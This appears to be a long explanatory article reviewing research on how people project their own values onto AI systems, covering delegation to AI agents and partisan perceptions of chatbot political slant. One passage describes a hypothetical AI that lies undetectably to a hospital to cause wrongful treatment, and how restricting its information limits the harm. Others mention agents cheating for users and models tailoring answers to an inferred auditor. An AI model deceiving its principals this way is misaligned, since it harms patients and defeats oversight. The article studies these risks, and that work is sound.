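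At θ = 1.5, this user expects to lose 0.81 by delegating and 1 by guessing, so she delegates whenever she would lose more than 0.81 by finding out about the charity. She then loses 2.25, more than twice what she would have lost by guessing.

Users with θ above 1.67 (1 divided by 0.6) or below −1.67 avoid delegating by mistake, because the AI seems too different from them to be worth using even after they read some of their own taste into it. If research takes a lot of effort, a user at 1.66 delegates and loses about 2.76, while a user at 1.68 guesses and loses 1. Among users with accurate beliefs, by contrast, those with more unusual tastes never do better than those with more ordinary ones.

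### How a better AI can leave a user worse off

To model anthropomorphic projection, He and colleagues assume that everyone has the same taste, θ = 0, and that the AI is biased. Let *r* = 0.15, again near the middle of their estimates, and keep σω at 1. If the AI's bias is always 7, the user expects to lose (0.15 × 7)² = 1.10 by delegating, which is worse than guessing, so she never uses it.

Now suppose the developer reduces the bias to 6. The user expects to lose 0.81 by delegating, so she delegates whenever *c* is higher than that. When she does, her true loss is 36, whereas with the worse AI she would have lost at most 1. A smaller bias could not hurt her if she kept to a fixed rule about when to delegate, or if her beliefs were accurate. It hurts her here because it leads her to delegate while the true bias is still far too large for delegating to be worthwhile.

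The example is extreme, because a bias of 6 is six times the typical variation among charities. If the user anticipated 80% of the bias instead of 15%, she would refuse any AI with a bias above 1.25, and her loss from delegating wrongly could not exceed about 1.56. The experiment also does not estimate σω, because participants knew the details of every task, so it cannot show whether any real chatbot's bias falls in the harmful range.

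Some users would delegate too little. A participant who gave away 50 of 100 tokens in the dictator game would expect to lose about 110 squared tokens by delegating to GPT-4o but would actually lose about 1. A participant who gave nothing would expect to lose about 490 but would actually lose about 2,400. The results about excessive delegation don't cover cases like the generous participant's, where an unusual taste and a consistent bias are in the same direction.

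### What the results depend on

Squaring the loss penalizes large errors heavily. If the loss were the plain distance from the ideal donation, guessing would lose 0.80 on average, and the user at θ = 1.5 would no longer delegate, because she would expect to lose 0.90. Users with θ between 0.80 and 1.33 would still sometimes delegate, though they never should. A user with *r* = 0.15 would still trust an AI with a bias of 5, but she would lose about six times as much as by guessing, compared with 25 times under squared loss. Overestimated agreement would therefore still lead users to delegate too much, but the harm relative to guessing would be smaller.

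The model also covers a single decision, so the user cannot learn from a bad result. Repeated use should help, but probably slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to delegate to an AI the more strongly they believed it would be correct. New evidence moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Those beliefs were about accuracy, whereas Maria may never find out what the right donation was, because that would take the research she delegated to avoid.

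People can also fail to notice a poor result even when they can see it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without asking for approval. In two of four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Being worse at bargaining is not the same as having different values, but a user who doesn't notice a bad deal has little reason to change her mind about the agent.

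Users would lose much less if they could edit the AI's choice before it took effect. Suppose the user at θ = 1.5 edits the unbiased AI's proposed donation. She believes it already includes 0.6 of her extra generosity, so she adds only the remaining 0.9. The final donation is 0.6 too low, for a loss of 0.36, compared with 2.25 without the edit. Many people seem to want this kind of control. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents, respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision.

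The model also applies to an AI that has learned some of its user's taste. In that case, θ stands for the part it has not learned, which may be large. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents contribute opinions to debates on behalf of absent users, using stored information about them. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and similar opinions are not necessarily wrong, but the pattern suggests that the agents often expressed the language model's usual answer more than their users' views.

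### When the user knows the AI may be misaligned

Maria never doubts her estimate of what the AI will do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who knows that an AI may be fully aligned or trying to cause harm, and who limits what the AI can influence.

Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats wrongly, so without more information it treats nobody and gets 0. It then shows an AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks which group needs treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do, so the hospital treats that whole group and loses 0.6 per patient.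 The hospital can't detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60% is the 40% it expected.

The hospital can protect itself by revealing less to the AI. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrongful treatment of at most 1% of patients.

Projection would also matter in Fudenberg and Liang's model, although they do not consider it. If the hospital has to choose between full access and none, full access is worthwhile when the hospital gives the best case a weight above 60%. A hospital that put the weight at 70% would expect to gain 0.1 per patient from full access, but if the justified weight was 50%, it should expect to lose 0.1. The hospital could reduce that loss by limiting the AI's influence, but Maria can't do the same because she must hand over the whole decision or none of it.

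### What people do when they can delegate

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both projection and a real decision to delegate in the same people, though several have tested parts of the argument.

The closest evidence comes from Ellis and Huang, whose participants picked an agent to choose lotteries for them, with real money at stake. Of these participants, 82% picked the agent they expected to match their own choices at least as well as the other would. This fits the assumption that people delegate according to perceived alignment. But participants stated their expectations after picking an agent, so some may have been justifying their pick. They also had to pick one of the agents, so the experiment can't show whether they would have delegated too much.

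In Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, the gap between perceived and actual alignment is easier to see.

Twelve people in the UK helped to design agents that would represent their preferences about household energy, and 10 of them strongly agreed that their agent did this well. When Fell put new questions to the people and their agents, the match between their answers ranged from nearly complete to nearly absent. The agents never chose "neither", as some people did, and their answers were much more alike than the people's were. The participants had not seen these later answers, and during the design interviews they had been able to correct the mismatches they noticed. Fell cautions that the sample is small and that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift, so there is no fixed set of correct answers for scoring the agents.

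Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, let people delegate real decisions about fairness, trust and cooperation to ChatGPT. People delegated 38% of the time when the other player would know about it and 41% when they would not. Some participants first answered seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, so that ChatGPT could act on their preferences. In He and colleagues' model, this personalisation should make delegation more attractive, but the rate was 39% with it and 40% without. Perhaps projection had already made the standard version seem similar enough, or perhaps people doubted that seven answers could describe them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't measure how much delegation would have been right.

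Perceived agreement may matter less when an AI will act for people than when it only advises them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a values questionnaire to build three AI advisors for each of 121 people. One matched the decision that the person's values favoured, one matched the reasons, and one matched both. In hypothetical tasks, people refused all three advisors 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Those who let an advisor act chose each of the three about equally often, although only one matched both the decision and the reasons.

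The same study offers a rough test of the prediction that people with unusual tastes delegate less. The third of participants with the strongest preference for one value over another refused help with drafting a message in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the weakest third. However, the relationship was not statistically significant for letting the AI act, which is closest to delegation in the model, and a strong preference is not necessarily an unusual one.

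People may also hand over a moral choice for reasons unrelated to expecting the AI to share their values. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. People requested cheating more often when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do.

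## How Democrats and Republicans see the political slant of chatbots

Studies of politics have usually asked people to read a chatbot's answer and say which side it favours, whereas the experiments on money and risk asked people to guess at choices they had not seen. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University published the largest of these political studies in 2025. Harrison (2025) explains in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they gave 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The topics included birthright citizenship, school vouchers and transgender rights. The researchers then measured perceived slant, the political side that readers said an answer favoured.

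According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans compared answers from two models at a time, without knowing which model had written which, and made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that respondents said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers could use these responses to calculate how often people found a model's answers slanted, and towards which party.

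One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty or keep it. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition, partly because an execution cannot be undone. It did not mention victims' families or whether the death penalty deters crime, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. A Google model's answer gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and respondents rated it neutral. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, as fairly right-slanted.

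### A left lean that both parties saw

For 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven companies' models. Respondents saw the largest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as large as in Google's. xAI's models came second, even though Musk has often complained about left-wing bias in AI.

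Averaged over all respondents, the perceived slants of Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business gives scores for two models, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents thought it favoured the Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and neither side on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents thought it favoured the Democrats on six topics, the Republicans on three and neither side on 21.

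The scores are also partly relative because respondents judged answers in pairs. If most models lean left, an even-handed answer may look conservative next to a typical one. Respondents could say that neither answer was biased, which limits the problem but may not remove it.

The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports that respondents rated all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they rated Musk's Grok as the most left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats and independents did, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five models.

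### What projection would predict

Republicans say that chatbots lean left, so people don't simply see their own politics in them. But people might still project their politics onto chatbots to a lesser degree, in which case we would expect a different pattern of answers.

Suppose an answer about the minimum wage leans slightly towards a rise, at *m* = +1 on the scale from −3 to +3. Maria is at +2 and Paul at −2. Each of them places the answer somewhere between where it really stands and their own position:

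*p* = (1 − ρ)*m* + ρ*u*.

If ρ is 0.2, Maria places the answer at +1.2 and Paul places it at +0.4. Both see that the answer favours a rise, but Paul sees a weaker lean. Weak projection would likewise lead Republicans to see a weaker left lean than Democrats see. Westwood and colleagues found that Republicans saw a stronger one. If people who rate slant are reporting *p*, these results are evidence against both weak and strong projection.

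The Republicans' ratings are the more useful test of whether users assume that chatbots share their politics. A Democrat who made that assumption would also say that chatbots lean left, so the Democrats' ratings don't prove that they read the answers accurately.

### Bias compared with what?

However, people who rate slant may not be reporting *p*. The researchers asked about bias, and readers can agree on where an answer stands but disagree about what a fair answer would be. This may have happened in Vallone and colleagues' study of television news. If most of Maria's friends want a large rise in the minimum wage, she may think a small rise is the middle position, which would be a false consensus about which position is neutral.

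Let λ be how far a reader's neutral point moves towards the reader's own position, so that the neutral point is λ*u*. The slant that the reader reports is the distance between *p* and that point:

slant = (1 − ρ)*m* + (ρ − λ)*u*.

The table shows what Maria and Paul would report about the same answer under different assumptions. Positive numbers mean a lean towards raising the minimum wage, and a negative ρ represents a contrast effect.

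| Assumption | ρ | λ | Maria places the answer at | Paul places the answer at | Slant Maria reports | Slant Paul reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate perception, same neutral point | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Projection only | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Contrast effect only | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Different neutral points only | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
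| Projection and different neutral points | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The bottom three rows match Westwood and colleagues' finding that both readers see a lean in the same direction, and that the reader on the opposite side sees a stronger one. The rows differ in where Paul places the answer. With a contrast effect, he exaggerates how far it is from his own view, while with different neutral points he places it exactly right. In the last row, he believes the answer is closer to his view than it is, but still calls it more biased than Maria does.

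The difference between the two readers depends only on ρ − λ, so the study shows that λ is larger than ρ but can't determine either value, even with another 10,000 respondents. To find out whether users think a chatbot shares their values, researchers would have to ask respondents where they stand on an issue and where they think the chatbot stands. Party is a poor substitute for respondents' own positions, because many Democrats and Republicans disagree with their party about the death penalty or school vouchers.

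### Which explanation fits best

If people perceived the slant accurately, that would explain why both parties saw a left lean, but not why Republicans saw more of it. Most likely, the answers leaned left at least a little, and something connected with party affected how strongly people said so.

In Vallone and colleagues' study, each side thought that the same broadcasts favoured the other. A contrast effect that strong is unlikely here, because Democrats said that most of the companies' models leaned towards their own party. A milder contrast effect is still possible.

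Different neutral points seem plausible for these questions, partly because "neutral" can mean giving both sides equal space or taking the average citizen's position. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, an article in The Decoder, cites Gallup polling in which a majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so an answer that gives equal space to abolition is to the left of the average American. Two people could describe that answer in the same way and still disagree about whether it is slanted. However, the students in Ross and colleagues' study largely agreed on how left-leaning their campus was, so people don't always place the middle near their own views. Nobody appears to have measured λ for chatbots.

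People may also hear plain facts as partisan. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because most of their questions depend on values, which facts can't settle, and because Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics.

The researchers got better evidence that readers were responding to the text by telling the models to take a neutral stance. The answers then contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Respondents saw less slant in them, thought they were of higher quality and were more inclined to trust them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. A fixed belief about AI or about one company cannot explain the change, because the questions stayed the same and respondents did not know which model they were reading.

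An instruction can make answers seem neutral without making them accurate. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Neutral answers may also favour the status quo, as he acknowledged to Harrison.

### Slant and quality

Respondents also rated the quality of the answers, and Republicans and Democrats each gave higher marks to answers slanted toward their own party than other respondents did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher marks to answers without a slant. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a chatbot that repeats their political views back to them.

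How far the ratings support this depends on who judges whether an answer is slanted. If slant is measured by the average judgement of all respondents, the result is strong, because it means that partisans prefer answers that people from both parties consider fair. The result may be partly circular if the same person rates both slant and quality, since someone who likes an answer has a reason to call it fair. And if people see positions near their own as neutral, a Republican may mostly agree with an answer she considers unslanted. She would then be rewarding agreement while sincerely preferring neutrality.

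The ratings also don't show whether people prefer neutral answers because they believe the chatbot shares their political views or because they find such answers more useful. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask the same people about the quality of the answers and the chatbot's political slant.

### Do the answers really lean left?

Several tests that don't rely on public ratings suggest that many chatbots' answers lean left. If they do, a Republican who says so is not mistaken about *m*. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that all six models tested leaned left on three political tests, although their answers changed when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Only Grok's answers had changed much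 as politics in Washington shifted.

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots in a way closer to ordinary use than quizzes, which usually force a model to agree or disagree with a short statement. It asked six chatbots political questions and sorted 30 answers from each by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The figure was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing social media platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

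OpenAI's models were at one end and Google's at the other, as in the public's 2025 ratings. This is some evidence that ordinary readers can tell which models lean more, though the two tests used different models.

Grok's slant is harder to identify. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that 40% of Grok's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, 33% gave only right-leaning ones and 27% gave both. On average that is close to balanced, but nearly three-quarters of the answers were one-sided. A user who asked about two or three topics could confidently and correctly judge the slant of those answers but misjudge Grok's overall slant. On trans rights, for example, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position.

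The Post's figures also depended heavily on its instructions, which told every chatbot to answer at a ninth-grade reading level and in no more than 30 words, leaving little room to present a second side. A critic of the test repeated it for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and then removed these restrictions. The critic also dropped questions that assigned a party a position with little support in that party, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources.

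| Test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments (%) | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 80 | 43.3 |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar to the Post's result | 38.0 |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Rerun without the instructions or the fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

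Even the instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have had an effect, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, but the effect was within the margin of error.

An answer can include both sides and still lean towards one. When the critic applied a stricter standard to the 95 GPT-5.5 answers in the last row, 67.4% were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. Claude's answers to the same questions were 81.1% even-handed and 15.8% centre-left. Two AI models scored the answers and the critic checked samples by hand, but Hall warns that AI models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He has the same objection to the tests AI companies run on their own models.

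The better test supports a mild left lean for GPT-5.5, but not a strong one. A Republican who calls the chatbot strongly left-wing would be about right if she had read the 30-word answers, but would be exaggerating if she had read the full-length ones. The 2025 ratings avoid this problem because respondents rated particular texts. But there was no independent measure of each text's slant, so the ratings cannot show how much Republicans overstated it and how much Democrats understated it.

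### What the wider public thinks

In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 American adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Their opinions about chatbot bias must come largely from other uses, from what they have heard or from guessing.

Few polls have asked Democrats and Republicans about the political slant of chatbots. No published poll appears to have asked whether ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude each lean left, lean right or are neutral, and then compared the parties' answers. The closest general question comes from a June 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, which asked whether generative AI is a "neutral" tool. Of those surveyed, 39% said it was not, 35% said it was, and 26% were unsure. The question did not mention politics, so some of those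 who answered no may have been thinking of nonpolitical assumptions built into the technology.

Polls that compare the parties' trust in chatbots find little difference. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) reports on an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. About one in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike trusted AI chatbots for political information most of the time or just about always, while more than half of Americans almost never trusted them. The parties differed widely on newspapers, television and radio, which more than half of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans trusted.

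The Center Square's *Poll* from June 2026 gives much higher figures, perhaps because it asked a different question, but the parties are again close. In that poll, 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said they trusted AI for information about politics and current events. The parties were also close in the Verasight poll of March 2026, in which 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help decide how to vote in the midterm elections. The Verasight poll had 1,000 respondents in total, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

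If Republicans widely believed that chatbots were against them, they would probably trust chatbots less than Democrats do, as is the case with traditional media. There is no such gap, which could mean that each party assumes chatbots are on its own side. More likely, most people have not thought about the matter, since few of them ask chatbots about politics.

In a survey experiment from December 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The participants then rated ChatGPT on a scale from a strong right-wing bias to a strong left-wing one. Most of those who had received no information about bias beforehand had no strong opinion. Republicans in this group were more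 likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which agrees with the results of Westwood and colleagues. However, participants gave these ratings just after ChatGPT had tried to change their minds, so the ratings are not quite what a poll would have found.

Other participants first read a short warning about ChatGPT's training data. Republicans read that the data leaned left, and Democrats read that they leaned right. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every conversation and was not told to take a party's side. Yet the warning made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see a bias against their own party, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. A stronger version, which added information about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reduced ChatGPT's effect on participants' economic beliefs by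 28%.

Some participants may only have repeated what the warning told them. But the result suggests that Republicans also see more left slant than Democrats do because they have heard more about it. Donald Trump and Musk have both called AI "woke", and Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in July 2025. Westwood and colleagues published their first results two months before the order, so it cannot explain them, but Musk had been making the accusation since at least 2023. Hiding the models' names would not have prevented such an effect, because a reader who believes that AI in general leans left can apply that belief to any answer.

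## Experiments in which researchers set the chatbot's political side

The ratings of commercial chatbots could not show how wrong either party was, because nobody knew exactly where the answers stood politically. Researchers can avoid this problem by instructing a chatbot to take a side. If they tell it to oppose a higher minimum wage and Maria, who supports one, says it mostly agreed with her, she has probably misread it. They can also assign the sides at random, so that a user's politics don't affect which chatbot she talks to.

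However, a chatbot may not write what the researchers instructed it to. Language models tend to be polite and concede points, so a chatbot told to disagree may do so only weakly. In that case *m* is closer to the user than the researchers intended, and a user who sees little disagreement may be partly right.

### Disagreement that people read as agreement

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss politics with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant picked the issue that mattered most to their vote and wrote a few sentences about it. The researchers then randomly assigned the chatbot to represent either the participant's party or the other one, and to either agree or disagree with what the participant had written. The chatbot had to begin its first message by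 naming the party whose viewpoint it represented and stating whether it agreed. After up to four exchanges, participants answered whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot's stance | Participants | Read the stance as intended (%) | Did not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Agrees | 488 | 96.5 | 3.5 |
| The other party | Agrees | 496 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
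| Participant's own | Disagrees | 502 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| The other party | Disagrees | 497 | 62.8 | 37.2 |

Eleven percent of participants failed to say that the chatbot agreed when it did, and 42% failed to say that it disagreed when it did, although its first sentence was supposed to make its disagreement clear. These figures count every answer except the intended one, so they may include some people who were unsure.

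The party label explains part of this. Participants were more likely to see agreement when the chatbot represented their own party, by 15 percentage points if it agreed with them and by 9 points if it didn't. But the label doesn't seem to be the main cause, because participants often misread the chatbot even when it took the stance they would expect from its party. When a chatbot from the other party disagreed with them, 37% missed the disagreement, twice the share who missed unexpected agreement from the other party. Averaged over both labels, participants misread disagreement about 31 points more often than agreement.

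Even the part that the label seems to explain may not all be misreading, because the same-party chatbots may really have disagreed more mildly. The model could be too accommodating, especially when it had to disagree with someone from its own party. The researchers lengthened the instruction to disagree for this reason, but that may not have fully solved the problem.

Participants could also doubt a chatbot's party label when its stance did not fit. They rated how accurately the chatbot represented its party's views, and the average rating was above the midpoint when it took the expected stance and below the midpoint when it did not. Someone who heard a Republican chatbot unexpectedly agree with her could notice the agreement and conclude that the chatbot did not represent Republican views well.

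Kim and colleagues suggest that the larger gap, between agreement and disagreement, arose because the chatbot's respectful tone made its disagreement less obvious. The instructions they gave the chatbot make this plausible. They told all four versions to stay respectful, but they also gave the disagreeing versions a passage about how people underestimate their common ground with the other party. That passage might well have led the chatbot to mix concessions into its objections. Before the experiment, one of the researchers read 100 simulated replies and found that 97 clearly kept to the assigned party and stance. Outright failures were therefore probably rare, but this check did not measure how strongly the chatbot disagreed, or whether its disagreement softened over several messages with a real person.

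Carelessness is a less likely explanation. Participants typically spent about 30 seconds reading each message, and inattentive people should have missed agreement about as often as disagreement, unless they tend to answer "agree" when they don't know.

Many of these participants seem to have thought the chatbot was closer to their own view than it was, but they were not necessarily projecting their views onto it. To test for projection, Maria and Paul would have to read the same answer. In this experiment, they would have had different chatbots whose positions depended on their users' views, so Maria's would argue against a higher minimum wage and Paul's would argue for one. If both users mistook courtesy for agreement, each would place the chatbot too close to their own side without having used their own opinion as a guide. Asking Paul to read Maria's conversation would help separate the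 two explanations. If he also thought the chatbot mostly agreed with her, its wording would be the more likely cause.

People who missed the disagreement seem to have enjoyed the conversation more. Participants whose own-party chatbot disagreed with them were 0.80 points less satisfied, on a five-point scale, than those whose own-party chatbot agreed. Among participants who read the stance correctly, the gap was 1.14 points. Feelings about the other party followed a similar pattern. Participants who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from the other party felt 2.3 points warmer towards that party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own. Among those who read the stance correctly, the difference was 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Missing the disagreement may have made the conversation more pleasant, but people who enjoyed the conversation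 may also have remembered more agreement than there was.

### A political side that the chatbot does not state

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They instructed the partisan versions to respond as a "radical left" Democrat or a "radical right" Republican, without using words such as "liberal" or "Republican". They did not tell participants that the model might be biased.

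The researchers tested the three versions on a standard political questionnaire. The partisan versions scored on their intended sides, while the neutral one refused to take a position on 76% of the questions. Participants then used their version to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and to get advice on how a mayor should divide spare funds among public safety, schools, welfare and veterans' services.

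At the end, participants said whether they thought the models had been "biased in any way". Among those who had used a partisan version, 54% of both Democrats and Republicans said it was likely or definitely biased. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that 17 of the 111 people who had used the neutral version, or 15%, said the same. Participants could therefore often tell a partisan model from a neutral one, but nearly half did not notice the bias of a model instructed to be radical. The unfamiliar topics probably made the bias harder to notice, since someone who has never heard of covenant marriage may not know which side usually supports it.

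Users can miss a chatbot's bias without assuming that it agrees with them. Suppose that Maria, who is on the left, and Paul, who is on the right, both get advice from the conservative model and think it is neutral. Maria then overestimates how much the model agrees with her, while Paul underestimates how much it agrees with him.

If people project their own views onto a model, those who share its bias should notice it less. The identical figures for Democrats and Republicans cannot show whether this happened, because each figure combines the liberal and conservative versions. If 40% of Democrats had noticed the liberal model's bias and 68% had noticed the conservative model's, and the percentages had been reversed for Republicans, both parties would still have averaged about 54%.

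Even separate figures for each version would not show whether participants thought the model shared their views, because a Democrat who calls the liberal model unbiased may only mean that its position is fair. Fisher and colleagues also asked participants how many of the model's comments they disagreed with. Those answers, broken down by party and version, would be a better measure of perceived alignment, but the study's main results do not include them.

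The hidden bias influenced people on both sides. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised the share of the budget for schools by 5.0 percentage points on average and cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points. The researchers found no sign that people who noticed the bias resisted it better. However, the groups were small, and people who notice bias may also differ from others in how easily they change their minds.

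### Judging a chatbot by its sources

Outside experiments, people can often find clues to a chatbot's politics, such as the company that made it or the websites it cites. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave 705 Americans such clues. They built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One drew on left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, while the other had right-leaning sources and instructions. Each chatbot's introduction listed examples of its sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, without calling the chatbot liberal or conservative. Each citation in an answer also had a blue or red badge.

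In the first of two studies, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false. They then checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated all eight again. Finally, they placed themselves and each chatbot on seven-point political scales. The perceived distance is the gap between where a person placed themselves and where they placed the chatbot, so a slightly liberal person who thought a chatbot was moderate had a distance of 1.

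Most people correctly identified each chatbot's political side, and liberals and conservatives generally saw their own side's chatbot as closer to them. But the ratings overlapped a good deal. If one rating of an opposing chatbot and one of a matching chatbot were picked at random, the opposing chatbot would be rated more distant only 29 percentage points more often than the matching one. Perhaps many people missed or discounted the clues to a chatbot's side. The chatbots may also have seemed less partisan than their sources, because every answer began with a verdict such as "true" or "false" and cited independent fact-checkers where possible.

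Perceived distance measures perceived alignment. It does not show whether people were right, because the researchers had no score on the same scale for each chatbot's actual position. Participants' ratings could still be used to test for projection. Everyone in the first study rated the same two chatbots, so if people project, conservatives should place the left-leaning chatbot further to the right than liberals do. The main results cannot show this because they give only distances, without direction.

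In the second study, 293 people saw the lists of sources and chose one chatbot to check all eight headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. When people have clues about chatbots' leanings, they evidently don't assume that all chatbots are equally likely to suit them. But they may not have been looking only for agreement. Most moderates and more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they knew its sources better or thought them more reliable.

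Perceived political distance from the chatbots made little difference to whether people believed them. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 1.09 in the second. When it correctly called a headline false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points, respectively. People also followed the chatbots' wrong answers, and trust in true headlines fell by about one point when a chatbot called them false.

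Distance mattered only for true headlines in the first study, and only when the headline itself was far from the participant's politics, as when a conservative read good news for Democrats. In the statistical model that He, Horne and Nevo fitted, each extra point of perceived distance from the chatbot changed the rise in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline).

For a headline four points away, this comes to about −0.1, so a chatbot that seemed three points more distant would raise trust by about 0.3 points less. The formula also implies that distant chatbots are more convincing about headlines close to the reader's own politics, but the researchers found no reliable difference there when they compared the groups directly. Perceived distance had no detectable effect on trust in false headlines. It also had no detectable effect on trust in any headlines in the second study,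 where most liberals and conservatives had chosen a chatbot from their own side.

### What a warning reveals about the default assumption

In an experiment on economic beliefs, DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what people thought of ChatGPT's politics rather than changing its instructions. If a warning that ChatGPT favours the other party makes it less persuasive, that may suggest something about what people assume when nobody warns them.

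Without a warning, the conversation lowered people's agreement with a mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.86 points with the stronger warning (28% smaller) and 0.93 points with the shorter one (23% smaller). The share of people who gave up the belief completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. Telling another group that AI systems may have biases, but not which way they lean, had no detectable effect. People therefore seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was on the other political side, rather than to the mention of bias alone.

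The transcripts suggest that people kept listening to the chatbot after being warned. The researchers had another language model compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the human argued more, then scored each conversation using about 30 of these comparisons. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than people who read no warning, but there was little evidence that they were more dismissive. They apparently took the chatbot's arguments seriously enough to look for flaws in them.

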